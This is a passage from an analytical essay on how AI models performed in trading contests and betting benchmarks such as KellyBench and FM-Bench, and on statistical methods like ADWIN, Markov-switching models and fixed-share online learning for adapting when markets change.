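9% × √17 = 37%.

Qwen3-Max's gain of 22% is well within that range. A trader with no edge would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. If six such traders traded independently, the best of them would do at least that well about four times in five.

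Qwen gained about 1.2% a day on average. Under the same assumptions, the standard error is 9%/√17, or 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about −3% to more than +5% a day. That range includes both rapid losses and exceptional gains. Even a trader with an excellent yearly Sharpe ratio of 2 would have an expected t-statistic of only 0.4 after 17 days.

The random-trading simulation in *Zero alpha* supports this conclusion, because the spread of its final profits looked much like the models'. DeepSeek and Qwen had both more than doubled their money by 27 October, but a week later they had lost most of those gains.

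The 32 results of Season 1.5 look like stronger evidence, but they come from the same two weeks and the same few shares. If they have an average correlation of 0.3, the formula for correlated outcomes makes them worth about

32 / (1 + 31 × 0.3) = 3.1

independent results.

More contests provide better evidence if they cover different periods and markets. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 arenas, according to ThinkAdvisor. Each had at least one profitable model, but the median model was profitable in only two. Having at least one profitable model in each arena is weak evidence of skill, because among eight independent traders who each have a 20% chance of profit, at least one will make money 83% of the time.

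The figure for median models is more informative. If the median model had an even chance of profit in each arena, and the arenas were independent, it would profit in two or fewer of the 11 only about 3% of the time. But the arenas aren't fully independent, because many use the same models and some may have covered the same market falls. A model can also lose money in a falling market and still do better than the market. Still, the count suggests that bad luck doesn't fully explain the losses, and fees and leverage are obvious possible causes.

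### Losses from fees and leverage

In the Season 1.5 contest that showed rivals' results, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. If every trade was as large as the account and cost 0.05% of its value, costs alone would have consumed about 8% of Grok's account and 51% of Qwen's. Leverage would have raised both figures.

Frequent trading was not profitable in HKU Business School's contest either. DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades, while the three most profitable models made between 500 and 800. Ten models are too few to show that the extra trades caused the losses, especially because DeepSeek and Gemini also used relatively high leverage.

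Nof1 tried to reduce trading fees before Season 1, after they had dominated its trial runs. It rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades, introduced leverage and tied the size of each position to the model's stated confidence. Sizing positions by confidence may have created a new problem, because it helps only if high-confidence trades do better, and Nof1 also found that confidence seemed unrelated to performance. Qwen routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, whatever their results.

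Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed one Bitcoin trade 443 times and made a profit on it, but a fall of only 1.5% in Bitcoin's price would have triggered its stop-loss order and cost it about a tenth of the account.

Leverage can also produce a sudden reversal that looks like a change of regime. Suppose a coin's price rises 7%, then falls 6.5%, back to where it started. An account that holds a position worth ten times its capital before each move goes from $10,000 to $17,000, and then to about $5,900. The trader seems to have become less skilled, even though the market has not changed. Leverage alone may explain the rise and fall of the leading accounts in Season 1.

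### Trading with tomorrow's news

An experiment at the investment firm Elm Wealth removed one of the hardest parts of trading, predicting the news. Bell, Haghani and White gave models the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day before publication, with all mentions of market moves blacked out (*Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?*, 2026). For example, a model could see Wednesday's page, which reported Tuesday's events, and bet at Monday's closing prices on US shares and 30-year government bonds. Each bet ended at Tuesday's close.

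The game covered 15 days, one in each year from 2008 to 2022. Each model played ten times, starting with an imaginary $1 million. The models were told to act as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor. In the table, "share bet" is the model's average bet on shares as a multiple of its wealth.

| Model | Correct direction | Share bet | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 10.8 | $2.59m |
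| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 6.9 | $1.47m |
| Grok 4 Fast | 48.8% | 11.9 | $0.97m |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.3% | 11.7 | $0.49m |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.9% | 5.2 | $3.34m |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 62.6% | 6.1 | $2.76m |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 14.6 | $0.53m |

Models that knew the news still sometimes misjudged its effect on prices. On the first of the 15 days, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast bet an average of 11 to 15 times their wealth that shares would fall. Shares rose 2.7%, so Grok's average bet lost about 40% of the model's wealth. On the second day, all four standard models bet on average that shares would rise, but shares fell.

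Gemini 2.5 Pro had a different problem. It was right more often than not and had an average daily return of 8.3%, but it lost almost half its money. A rough formula for compound growth explains why:

growth per period ≈ average return − variance/2.

Gemini's daily returns had a standard deviation of 53.3%, so the formula gives 0.083 − 0.533²/2, or about −6% a day. Over 15 days, that compounds to a loss of about 60%, not far from the actual loss of 47%.

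Bell and colleagues then told the models to read the firm's book on bet sizing before playing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average share bet fell from 14.6 to 3.3 times its wealth, and its final wealth rose from $0.53 million to $1.30 million. Its accuracy barely changed, from 55% to 58%. Claude Opus 4.7 also made smaller bets, but its final wealth fell from $3.34 million to $1.37 million, because smaller bets earn less for a trader who is usually right. All four companies' models had explained correct bet sizing when asked about a biased coin, so they had the knowledge but did not apply it to shares and bonds.

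People found the game hard too. The Economist's *Why ChatGPT, Claude and finance students still struggled to profit on sharemarket* reports that 118 volunteers, most of them graduate finance students, gained an average of 3.2% in the original version, and one in six lost everything. Five professional traders gained 130% on average. They were right only 63% of the time, but they bet more when they were confident and sometimes didn't bet at all.

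The results on accuracy warrant more caution than those on bet size. The models' training text probably covered all 15 days. Bell and colleagues told the models to use only general knowledge and reasoning, but such instructions failed in Lopez-Lira and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o could also date old front-page headlines in those tests. The stronger models may therefore have been more accurate because they remembered more. The sample is also small, with only 30 distinct bets (two assets on each of 15 days). The standard error of an accuracy score is therefore about nine percentage points, and playing the same days ten times barely reduces it.

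The experiment also doesn't fully remove non-stationarity, because some interpretation errors may reflect concept drift in how prices react to news. The bet-sizing result is more secure, because Gemini went from a loss to a profit on the same days with almost the same accuracy. More frequent retraining on market data won't fix a model that loses money by betting too much.

### A test that would isolate change

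Recall, a company that runs AI trading contests, points out in its newsletter *In the Arena* that live market conditions never repeat, so it is hard to isolate why an agent did well or badly.

Two of the research benchmarks contain partial tests. Chen and colleagues compared models in a falling market (January to April 2025) and a rising one (May to August). Every model did worse than buying and holding in the falling market and better in the rising one. The models may adapt badly to falling markets, but an agent that always preferred more volatile shares would produce the same pattern.

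Yu and colleagues recalculated each model's returns as if it had held its portfolio from several days earlier. If models respond usefully to new information, the older portfolios should do worse. Delays reduced the average return on Polymarket by about two percentage points, but a two-day delay made almost no difference to returns on shares. This is a sensible way to measure whether new decisions add value, but it doesn't show whether the relation between news and prices had changed.

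A better test would run the same agent in two simulated markets that have the same volatility, fees and permitted bet size, and differ only in whether a pattern changes. Suppose shares fall 5% 20 times in 200 days, and rebound by an average of 0.3% the day after each fall. This pattern lasts throughout in the stable market, but in the changing market, shares fall a further 0.3% on average instead of rebounding from the eleventh fall onward. The opportunity is just as large after the change, but the right trade is the opposite one.

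Each comparison would then answer a different question:

- A loss in the stable market would point to luck, costs or a failure to find the pattern. Repeated runs would average out the luck.
- A third market with no pattern at all would show how much the agent loses by trading when there is nothing to gain.
- The gap between the stable and changing markets would measure the effect of the change.
- A simple statistical rule that looks for reversals would show how much of that gap was avoidable, since any trader needs time to notice a change.

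Both markets should also use the same random price moves. An agent that buys on all 20 occasions would earn 6 percentage points less in the changing market, before compounding. If single trades have a standard deviation of 4%, that gap would reach two standard errors after about 70 pairs of independent runs. With the same random moves in both markets, the moves cancel out and the gap is visible in a single pair. They cancel less completely for an agent that changes its trades after the reversal, so researchers would still need to repeat the test.

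A simulated market might be too simple. A model that handles one clean reversal could still fail when several relations change slowly at once, so researchers could repeat the test with gradual changes and with patterns taken from real price data. They would also need new patterns for each generation of models, because published test markets soon become part of the training text.

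## Whether models revise a strategy that has stopped working

When a strategy stops working, a trader has to notice, act and choose something better. An AI agent can fail at any of these steps, and its returns seldom reveal which. Suppose an agent buys every share that falls 5%, and the usual rebounds turn into further falls:

- If the agent doesn't notice the change, it keeps buying because it never compares recent results with its forecasts.
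- If it notices but doesn't act, it records in its notes that the rebounds have stopped and keeps buying anyway.
- If it acts wrongly, it switches to something worse, perhaps by doubling its stakes to win back the losses.

Failing to notice that a strategy has stopped working is a fault only when the change is detectable in the data. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a test of Centaur, a language model built to imitate people in psychology experiments. One option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the two swapped. If a player starts with even odds that a swap has happened and keeps choosing the option that used to pay more, about five rounds are enough to raise those odds to 64 to 1. Centaur moved only weakly toward the better option, and in some runs it didn't move at all. A change in a share's returns is far harder to detect, and even an excellent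 trader could miss it for years.

### A season of football bets

Football betting falls between these extremes because a season provides hundreds of similar events with clear results. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had five frontier models bet through a replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Each model played the season five times, starting with £220.

The season had 120 matchdays. On each one, the agent saw the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds from shortly before kick-off. It could bet on a home win, a draw or an away win, or on whether a match would have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. The simulation then settled the bets and supplied the latest results and player statistics, which the agent could use to refit its forecasting model.

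The agents had no internet access and wrote their own forecasting programs using match results since 1993 and player data since 2008. They had to bet at least once per matchday, but a one-penny bet was enough. A run took 500 to 1,000 tool calls and cost about $2,000 for a model like GPT-5.4.

After each matchday, the agent's reward was

ln(money after the bets / money before the bets).

These rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of final to starting wealth. Losing half the money scores −0.69 and then gaining 50% scores +0.41, so the total is negative, and the agent has a quarter less than it started with. Losing everything scores minus infinity. The reward therefore discourages ruinous stakes, which a reward for average profit would not.

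### The Kelly criterion

The stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth is the Kelly criterion, which the researcher John Kelly published in 1956. If a bet wins with probability p and pays a profit of r for each pound staked, the best fraction of one's money to stake is

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r.

For an even-money bet, r is 1 and the formula becomes 2p − 1, the rule used earlier for share forecasts. If f is negative, the right stake is zero.

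The season opened with Burnley against Manchester City. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6's program gave a draw a 26.9% chance. The odds were 5.5, so a winning £1 bet would return £5.50, a profit of £4.50. The formula gives

f = (4.5 × 0.269 − 0.731) / 4.5 = 0.107.

The agent staked a quarter of this, or 2.7% of its £220, which came to about £6.

Bettors often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount because p is an estimate. When the odds are fair, the long-run growth rate from full Kelly staking is

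D(truth, market) − D(truth, bettor),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The bettor's money grows only if their probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, the odds imply 45% and the bettor estimates 60%. The bettor is right that the odds are too generous, but a full Kelly stake is 27% of their money and loses about 1.5% per bet in the long run. A quarter of that stake gains about 0.5%.

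Cautious staking limits the losses from a bad forecast but doesn't correct the forecast. Opus's program also gave Burnley, who had just been promoted, a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions, when the odds implied 12.5%. The agent staked £17 on Burnley, £6 on the draw and £5 on fewer than three goals. City won 3–0, and the agent lost all £28.

### Every model lost on average

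In the table below, the forecast gap is the agent's average log penalty minus the market's, for the bets the agent placed. A positive gap means that the market's forecasts were better. The last column gives the researchers' overall rating of how much each model adapted during the season.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Forecast gap | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | +0.016 | Full |
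| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | +0.016 | Partial |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | +0.054 | Partial |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | +0.068 | Minimal |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | +0.080 | None |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. The best run owed much to luck. GPT-5.4 recovered late in the season when it won an £8.64 bet at odds of 10.

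These losses don't by themselves show that the agents failed to adapt, because there may have been little profit to find. The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%. On an evenly balanced bet, this gives odds of about 1.90, so a bettor has to be right 52.7% of the time to break even. GPT-5.4 placed 115 bets on average. A bettor with no edge who staked 2% of their money on each of that many bets would lose about 11% to the margin. Odds just before kick-off are also especially hard to beat because they reflect late news that the agents didn't receive, such as an injury to a key player.

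An agent could, however, have concluded that it had no edge and stopped risking money. Betting a penny on every matchday would have lost at most £1.20, or 0.5% of the starting money, and every model lost more than that on average. One GPT-5.4 run mostly did this. After about 160 tool calls to build its forecasts, it found that their average penalty was 0.974, slightly worse than the market's 0.971, and it placed penny bets on 60% of matchdays.

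### Changes the agents missed

Every season, three clubs from the division below replace the bottom three clubs in the Premier League. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general way to handle these newcomers. Luton Town had last played in the top division in 1992, so the agents' data contained none of its matches in the Premier League. Burnley's most recent Premier League matches were from 2021–22, and Sheffield United's were from 2020–21.

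This is mostly covariate shift. The clubs were new to the data, but the relation between a club's strength and its results may have stayed much the same. The league data also contained almost 90 earlier promotions, which an agent could have used to estimate how promoted clubs usually fare. One Kimi run instead used Sheffield United's win rate over all its past Premier League seasons, and calculated a 233% edge on the club when it was at the bottom of the table.

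Two GPT-5.4 runs found a partial solution by relying on the bookmakers' odds, which already accounted for promotion. This avoids absurd bets on newly promoted teams, but a forecast that copies the odds can't beat them.

Scoring also changed, with an average of 3.28 goals per match compared with 2.67 historically, and 82 draws where 97 would be typical. If goals follow a Poisson distribution, the usual simple model for such counts, an increase of this size reaches two standard errors after about 29 matches, or three rounds of fixtures. The shortage of draws was much harder to detect, reaching only about 1.8 standard errors by the end of the season. Grady and colleagues found that 22 runs systematically misjudged draws or outsiders. Some of the error on draws was therefore excusable, but an agent that checked its goal forecasts could have noticed the change in scoring by September. Bookmakers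 could have noticed it too, so an agent would not necessarily have profited from it.

### Noticing without acting

GLM-5 often identified its mistakes but didn't correct them. In one run it wrote three reviews of its own performance, blaming its losses on assuming a fixed 25% chance of a draw and on overrating home teams, but it corrected neither problem. It had predicted home wins 40% of the time in matches where they happened about 30% of the time. In another run it recognised on the first matchday that its apparent edge on Luton was an error and stopped betting on Luton's matches, but it continued to bet freely on the other two promoted clubs.

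Opus 4.6 repeatedly noted that its forecasts for promoted clubs looked implausible, but followed them because they came from its model. The instructions may have encouraged this, since Grady and colleagues told agents to follow a rules-based strategy or lose their whole bankroll, to stop them from using remembered results. Agents could still change their rules, and the run that lost £28 on the opening match did so. It concluded that its program relied too heavily on how often home teams usually win, and replaced it with a blend of a goals model and the bookmakers' odds. Its bankroll recovered from a low of £135 to £219, almost exactly where it had started.

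Some failures to carry out a plan were unrelated to changes in the environment. In seven runs, the agent wrote code for the Kelly formula but never used it when placing bets. In one Kimi run, the agent had a correct staking function but couldn't run the program because it kept formatting its commands incorrectly. It then sent a garbled command that staked 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. In eight runs, the agent declared the season finished while matches remained.

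Optiver found similar gaps in simulated trading, using the intern games and a test designed for traders six months into the job. Models would correctly adjust a price after new information, make a trade, and then fail to adjust again when more signals arrived.

A small example shows why one adjustment is not enough. Suppose an asset is worth either 90 or 110 with equal probability. Half of all traders know the true value, and the other half buy or sell at random. A market maker who sees one buyer should raise its estimate of the value from 100 to 105, because informed traders buy only if the asset is worth 110. A second buyer in a row should raise the estimate to 108. A model that stops at 105 and sells to the second buyer at 106 loses 2 on average, even though its first adjustment was correct.

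The models also recognised counterparties with better information and then traded with them at prices that implied a loss. When the models had an edge, they often bet too little, the opposite of the overbetting in Elm Wealth's experiment. Optiver didn't name the models or publish error rates, so readers can't tell how common these failures are. Optiver reports that newer models did better in the six-month test but still fell short of its traders.

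*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a longer simulation with newer models, showed the same gap between plans and actions. In it, 15 models managed a football club for 20 simulated years, buying players, paying wages and investing in facilities. In a league where the models competed against each other, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players, and in year 19 that its reserves should go into young players. It finished with about 2.1 billion in unspent cash, most of which counted for little in the final score.

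### Changing to something worse

An agent can also respond to losses too readily. One GPT-5.4 run in KellyBench tracked the returns of four betting rules and switched to whichever had done best. This was the most sophisticated adaptive strategy among the model's five runs, and it had the worst result, a loss of 32.9%.

Luck may explain the result, but choosing the rule with the best recent record has a weakness, because that rule will often just be the luckiest. For bets at odds of 3.0, the average return over 30 bets has a standard error of about 26 pence per pound staked. A Gemini run made a plainer mistake by loosening its standards until it accepted bets with an expected loss of up to 10%, and it went bankrupt.

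In the transfer market of *FM-Bench*, each selling club had a hidden minimum price, and an agent learned only whether the club accepted its bid. The median model made 30 offers for every player it signed. Gemini 3.5 Flash needed 73, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the 15 models, needed nine. A script that could read the hidden prices needed one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn the true prices from hundreds of rejections.

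The comparison with the script is too harsh, because no agent could know the hidden price in advance, and every rejection raised it. Suppose the minimum starts at 20 million and rises by 5% with each rejection. An agent that bids 15 million and adds 2 million each time would succeed on its seventh bid, at 27 million, whereas it would have succeeded on its fourth if the minimum had stayed fixed. Raising bids in small steps is a sensible way to find a fixed price, but it works badly when each rejection raises the price. A trader whose orders move the market faces a similar problem.

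Even the best model's figure, nine offers per signing, is weak evidence about whether it learned. Claude Fable 5 made only about ten offers per run, so it signed roughly one player this way in 20 years. It largely stopped bidding after the first two seasons. In the league with other models it bid about nine times as often, so it apparently adjusted how much it traded to the market. Bidding less may have been a better response to repeated rejection than learning to bid more accurately.

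Frequent changes of tactics didn't help in *FM-Bench* either. Claude Fable 5, which had the highest average score, never changed its team's formation or style of play after choosing them, while the lowest-scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed them an average of 31 times per run. But the relation between tactical changes and scores was inconsistent across the three simulated worlds, and losing teams have more reason to experiment. One human player benefited from changing course after finding that releasing cheap reserve players left the squad short when others were injured. Even so, four of the six human players were eventually fired.

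### Did adaptation pay?

Grady and colleagues also sorted the KellyBench runs by how much the agent adapted. Fully adaptive runs lost 11.1% on average, partly adaptive runs lost 49.6%, and runs that never adapted lost 70.0%. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how common adaptation was. According to the text, most runs never refitted their statistical models after the season started, but the table of failures lists only seven such runs.

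The models that adapted also wrote better forecasting programs, chose stakes more carefully and made fewer errors with the tools, so the difference in returns does not isolate the effect of adaptation. If adaptation had no effect and every run earned its model's average return, a group split equally between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 would lose about 10% and one split between Gemini and Kimi would lose about 78%. That gap is at least as large as the one observed.

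Comparing runs of the same model removes some of this problem, but the results conflict:

- Gemini's only run that retrained its model gained 33.7%, while the other four lost 91% on average. The successful run also kept its stakes small, and a coding error held them down further by calculating them from a fixed £200 instead of its growing bankroll.
- Opus's best run gained 21.5% without adapting at all. It used the same program all season, with quarter-Kelly stakes and a cap of 8% of its money per bet.

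Adaptation can also reduce losses without improving forecasts. The researchers praise an Opus run for cutting its stakes after a series of losses and the GPT-5.4 run for switching to penny bets. When the average bet loses money, betting less raises returns. This is a valuable response to a failing strategy, but it isn't evidence that the agent had learned the new relation between its data and the results. Bankruptcy also makes the agents harder to compare, because one that loses everything early has no chance to adapt later.

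A better experiment would use one model and one staking rule in every run, and randomly choose which runs could refit their forecasts. It would need to cover several seasons, because all 25 runs bet on the same matches and one surprising result could affect many of them.

### Literature, tools and human bettors

Poor results might reflect a lack of knowledge or poor software around the model. To test this, Grady and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a research report and more than 30 papers on football forecasting and betting. In a second version, they ran it with Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running coding agents. They ran each version three times, and both ended with less money on average than the original setup.

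The researchers also scored every strategy against a 52-point checklist they drew up with professional betting experts. The criteria included whether the agent used fractional Kelly stakes, tracked changes in team strength or treated promoted teams separately. Opus had the highest average score of the five models, at 26.5%. Access to the literature did not raise its score. The agent read the report but didn't read all the papers thoroughly, and mainly responded by relying more on the Dixon–Coles model, a well-known method from 1997 that specialists now consider outdated.

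When the researchers gave Opus the checklist itself, its score rose to 55.0% and its average loss fell to 0.7%. This suggests that Opus could carry out more good practices than it chose to on its own. The improvement in returns is less certain, because Opus's original five runs had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, which implies a standard error of about 14 points for an average of three runs.

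Two people also built strategies, with a week each:

| Strategy | Return | Bets |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced football modeller | +5.1% | 39 |
| AI researcher new to betting | −4.3% | 140 |
| Dixon–Coles model | −15.4% | 249 |

The experienced modeller tested about 260 possible predictors and kept fewer than ten. Several of the rejected predictors had worked for a few seasons and then failed in the final backtest, which means that much of the adaptation took place before the first bet. The strategy scored 73.1% on the checklist, but its profit is weak evidence of an edge because, by the modeller's own probabilities, it would lose money in 38% of such seasons. The paper also says that Dixon–Coles beat every AI model, although GPT-5.4 and Opus did better in the paper's own figures.

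The AI models may have had an advantage because the season ended before their training cutoffs. GPT-5.4 wrote that it remembered the score of the Burnley match before turning to its program's forecast. Grady and colleagues found no sign that agents exploited such memories, but instructions to ignore them are an unreliable safeguard, as the tests on economic data showed. Memory should have raised returns, so it can't explain the losses. It could have contributed to the few profitable runs, and settling that would require a test on a season played after the models' training cutoffs.

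## Statistical methods for adapting to change

The agents in KellyBench decided when to refit a forecast or abandon a rule. Statistical methods replace that judgement with a fixed procedure. Each procedure assumes that the market changes in a particular way, whether slowly, suddenly, or back and forth between known regimes, and works poorly when it changes in some other way.

### Gradual drift

If change is slow, the simplest response is a rolling refit. A trader fits a model to the latest two years of data, uses it for a month, then moves the window forward by a month and fits the model again. Every day in the window counts equally, and days that leave it stop counting, so an estimate can change even when nothing new has happened in the market. When a 10% crash drops out of a 500-day window, the average daily return rises by 0.02 percentage points, about half an ordinary share's average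 daily return.

Exponential weighting avoids these jumps. An observation that is k days old gets a weight of λ^k, where λ is slightly below 1. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted days that would give an equally precise average:

(1 + λ) / (1 − λ).

With λ = 0.98, the effective sample size is 1.98/0.02 = 99 days. The weights halve every 34 days, and the average age of the data is 49 days, the same as in a 99-day window. Under steady drift, exponential weighting therefore has the same noise and lag as the window.

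Exponential weighting does slightly better than a rolling window when the expected return drifts at random. In the earlier example, the best window, 173 days, had a typical error of 0.107%, while the best decay rate, λ = 0.99, has an error of 0.100%. How quickly old data is discounted matters far more than the shape of the weights, since λ = 0.999 would raise the error to 0.22%. A trader can't observe the right rate directly, which is why Capponi and colleagues' tournament uses the data to choose the window.

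### Sudden breaks

A drift detector looks for a break and discards the data from before it. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced one of the best-known detectors, ADWIN. It stores a window of recent results, such as whether each forecast was right (1) or wrong (0), and the window grows while nothing changes. As results arrive, ADWIN tries different ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. In its simplest form, it drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than

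√( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

The parameter δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each test.

Suppose a trading rule was right on 55% of the last 2,500 trading days, and from today it is right on only 45%. With δ at 5%, the expected gap between the two averages crosses the threshold after about 830 trading days, more than three years. If the rule's accuracy instead fell from 80% to 40%, this would take 39 days. The number of results needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the change, so detectors work much better for large breaks than for the small ones that can ruin a trading rule.

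For large changes, much of the detection delay may come from how often the software runs its test. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) calculates that when a program runs ADWIN's test only once every 32 observations, the average delay is about 23 observations. A trader with daily data would then detect an obvious break about a month late on average, but could avoid most of this delay by testing every day.

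A more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms. Suppose a strategy has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1, and a trader reviews it once a year. If the trader stops whenever the year's return is more than one standard deviation below the old average, a healthy strategy triggers a false alarm about once in six years. After the edge disappears, the trader takes two years on average to notice. With a threshold of two standard deviations, false alarms come about once in 44 years, but noticing takes more than six years on average.

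The choice takes a different form in each detector. *FLAME* (2024) describes it for the Page–Hinkley test, which compares averages with a fixed threshold. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes it for window sizes, where large windows can miss rapid changes and small ones can miss gradual changes. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) found that existing detectors seldom miss a change but raise many false alarms. In trading, a false alarm is harmful because it discards good data. If ADWIN keeps only the last 39 days, the average return of a share with 1% daily volatility has a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, about four times the average.

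Some detectors monitor only the inputs, so they don't have to wait for results. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) contrasts these with detectors such as ADWIN, which usually need to know whether each forecast was right. An input detector can find covariate shift, but it can miss concept drift completely because the inputs may look unchanged.

### Regimes that return

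A change detector discards data from before the change, which is wasteful if the old conditions return. The economist James Hamilton developed the standard model for conditions that recur, and his survey of the field illustrates it with an economy moving into and out of recession. According to EViews' *User's Guide*, his 1989 model of GDP uses constant transition probabilities, meaning that the chance of moving from one regime to another never changes.

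In a Markov-switching model, the market is in one of a few regimes that nobody observes directly. *Markov Switching* (2020) explains that today's regime depends only on yesterday's regime and a matrix of transition probabilities. A program estimates the matrix and each regime's distribution of returns from past data, then updates the probability of each regime every day.

Suppose the average return is zero in both regimes, and daily volatility is 0.8% in the calm regime and 2% in the turbulent one. A calm day has a 2% chance of leading to a turbulent day, and a turbulent day has a 95% chance of leading to another. Yesterday the model put the probability of turbulence at 10%. Today the market falls 2.5%:

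1. Before the fall, the probability that today is turbulent is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 11.3%.
2. A normal distribution gives a return of −2.5% a density of 0.0913 in the turbulent regime and 0.0038 in the calm one, so the fall is about 24 times as likely in turbulence.
3. The updated probability is (0.113 × 0.0913) / (0.113 × 0.0913 + 0.887 × 0.0038) = 75%.

The volatility forecast for the next day rises from 1.0% before the fall to about 1.75%. A trader who wanted to keep risk constant would cut positions by over 40%.

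One day's return gives far less information about the market's direction. If both regimes had a volatility of 1%, and their average daily returns were +0.1% and −0.1%, the same fall would raise the probability of the bad regime only from 11% to 17%. Regime models are therefore more useful for controlling risk than for predicting whether prices will rise.

The model fails when a regime has no precedent, because its probabilities must add up to 100% across the regimes it already contains, even if none of them fits. If the market fell 8%, the model above would give the turbulent regime a probability of almost 100%, even though a fall that large should happen on only one turbulent day in about 32,000.

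A regime model of shares and bonds fitted to data from 2000 to 2021 could have failed in 2022 by choosing whichever known regime fitted best and continuing to recommend bonds as protection. Adding a spare regime wouldn't have helped much, because the model would have had no data from which to estimate that regime's returns. A trader can still monitor how likely new data are under all the known regimes combined. A long run of very low likelihoods suggests that the list of regimes is incomplete.

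### Learning without a model of the market

Online learning requires no assumption about how returns arise. A program divides money among candidate strategies, observes their returns, and adjusts their shares. Researchers measure the result by *regret*, which is how far the program falls short of a comparison strategy chosen with hindsight. The comparison is the best single candidate for static regret, and the best sequence of candidates with at most K switches for tracking regret.

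The information theorist Thomas Cover introduced the universal portfolio in 1991. Its candidates are constant mixes, such as 50% in each of two assets, rebalanced daily to keep those proportions. Rebalancing can be profitable even when no asset rises over time. Suppose one asset is cash and the other doubles one day and halves the next. A 50–50 mix gains 50% on the first day and loses 25% on the second, a gain of 12.5% over two days, before trading costs.

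Cover's method divides the starting money equally among all possible mixes and lets each grow. Mixes that do well hold a growing share of the money, so no one has to choose a learning rate. With two assets, the method's wealth after T days is always at least 1/(T + 1) of the best mix's wealth. The shortfall in average growth is therefore at most ln(T + 1)/T a day, which approaches zero slowly. After ten years, the guarantee still allows a shortfall of 0.31% a day, many times the average daily return on shares.

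The guarantee is stronger with fewer candidates. A fund that splits its money equally among N strategies always ends with at least 1/N of what it would have had with all its money in the best one, because that strategy received 1/N of the money at the start. Xie, Lin and Ching (2026) built such a fund from 19 strategies in *Gated Payoff-Weighted Net Profit Maximization For Online Portfolio Selection With Transaction Costs*. Under the guarantee, the best strategy could end with at most 19 times as much as the fund, and in nine tests it ended with 1.9 to 5.8 times as much.

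A small static regret is little comfort if the best strategy changes. The fixed-share rule, which Herbster and Warmuth published in 1998, is designed for that case. After each day, it updates the weight of every strategy in two steps:

1. It multiplies each weight by e^(η × return) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. A higher learning rate η moves money to recent winners faster.
2. It replaces each weight q with (1 − α)q + α/N, so that every strategy keeps at least α/N of the money.

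Without the second step, the rule is called Hedge. Suppose strategy A gains 1% a day for 100 days and then loses 1% a day for the next 100, while strategy B does the opposite. The table shows the sum of daily returns in percentage points, without compounding, for η = 50 and α = 0.01.

| Method | First 100 days | Last 100 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Always B | −100 | +100 | 0 |
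| Hedge | +98 | −99 | −1 |
| Fixed share | +97 | +88 | +185 |
| Switching with hindsight | +100 | +100 | +200 |

Hedge has a static regret of only one point, but after 100 days it has almost nothing in B and needs another 100 days of B winning to return to equal weights. Fixed share still holds 0.8% in B at the switch, so it loses money for five days and then has more in B than in A.

The example is unrealistically easy because the better strategy wins every day. With noisy returns, a learning rate this high would mostly react to luck, while a lower one would take much longer to adjust to the switch.

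Low regret also doesn't guarantee a profit. Suppose every return in the example were two percentage points lower, so that the better strategy lost 1% a day and the worse one lost 3%. Both rules depend only on differences between returns, so their weights and regret would be unchanged. Fixed share would still finish within 15 points of the best possible switching, but it would lose about 1.1% a day. Including cash as a candidate helps, because low regret then limits how far the trader can fall behind holding cash.

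*Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (Liu and Hsieh, 2026) extended the theory to include trading costs. The candidates are portfolios based on different lengths of price history. Moving money between candidates requires trades beyond those each candidate makes itself. If the cost rate is c, these extra trades cost at most c times the total change in the candidates' weights each day. With suitable settings, fixed share's average tracking regret still approaches zero if the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of days.

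That guarantee is also weak over a trader's horizon. With eight candidates, 750 days, three switches, no costs, and daily returns between −5% and +5%, Liu and Hsieh's formula allows a shortfall of about 1.4% a day against the best switching sequence. The method may do much better in practice, but a trader needs evidence of that from market data.

### Correcting the range instead of the forecast

Conformal inference turns any forecast into a range based on its past errors, so a trader who can't improve the forecast may still be able to learn how wrong it is likely to be. If 90% of recent errors were smaller than two percentage points, the 90% range is the forecast plus or minus two points. This works if future errors resemble past ones, which a change in the market can prevent.

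Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the range after every outcome. Let a be the target miss rate, say 10%, and let aₜ be the rate that the program uses to set today's range. The update is

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ × (a − missₜ),

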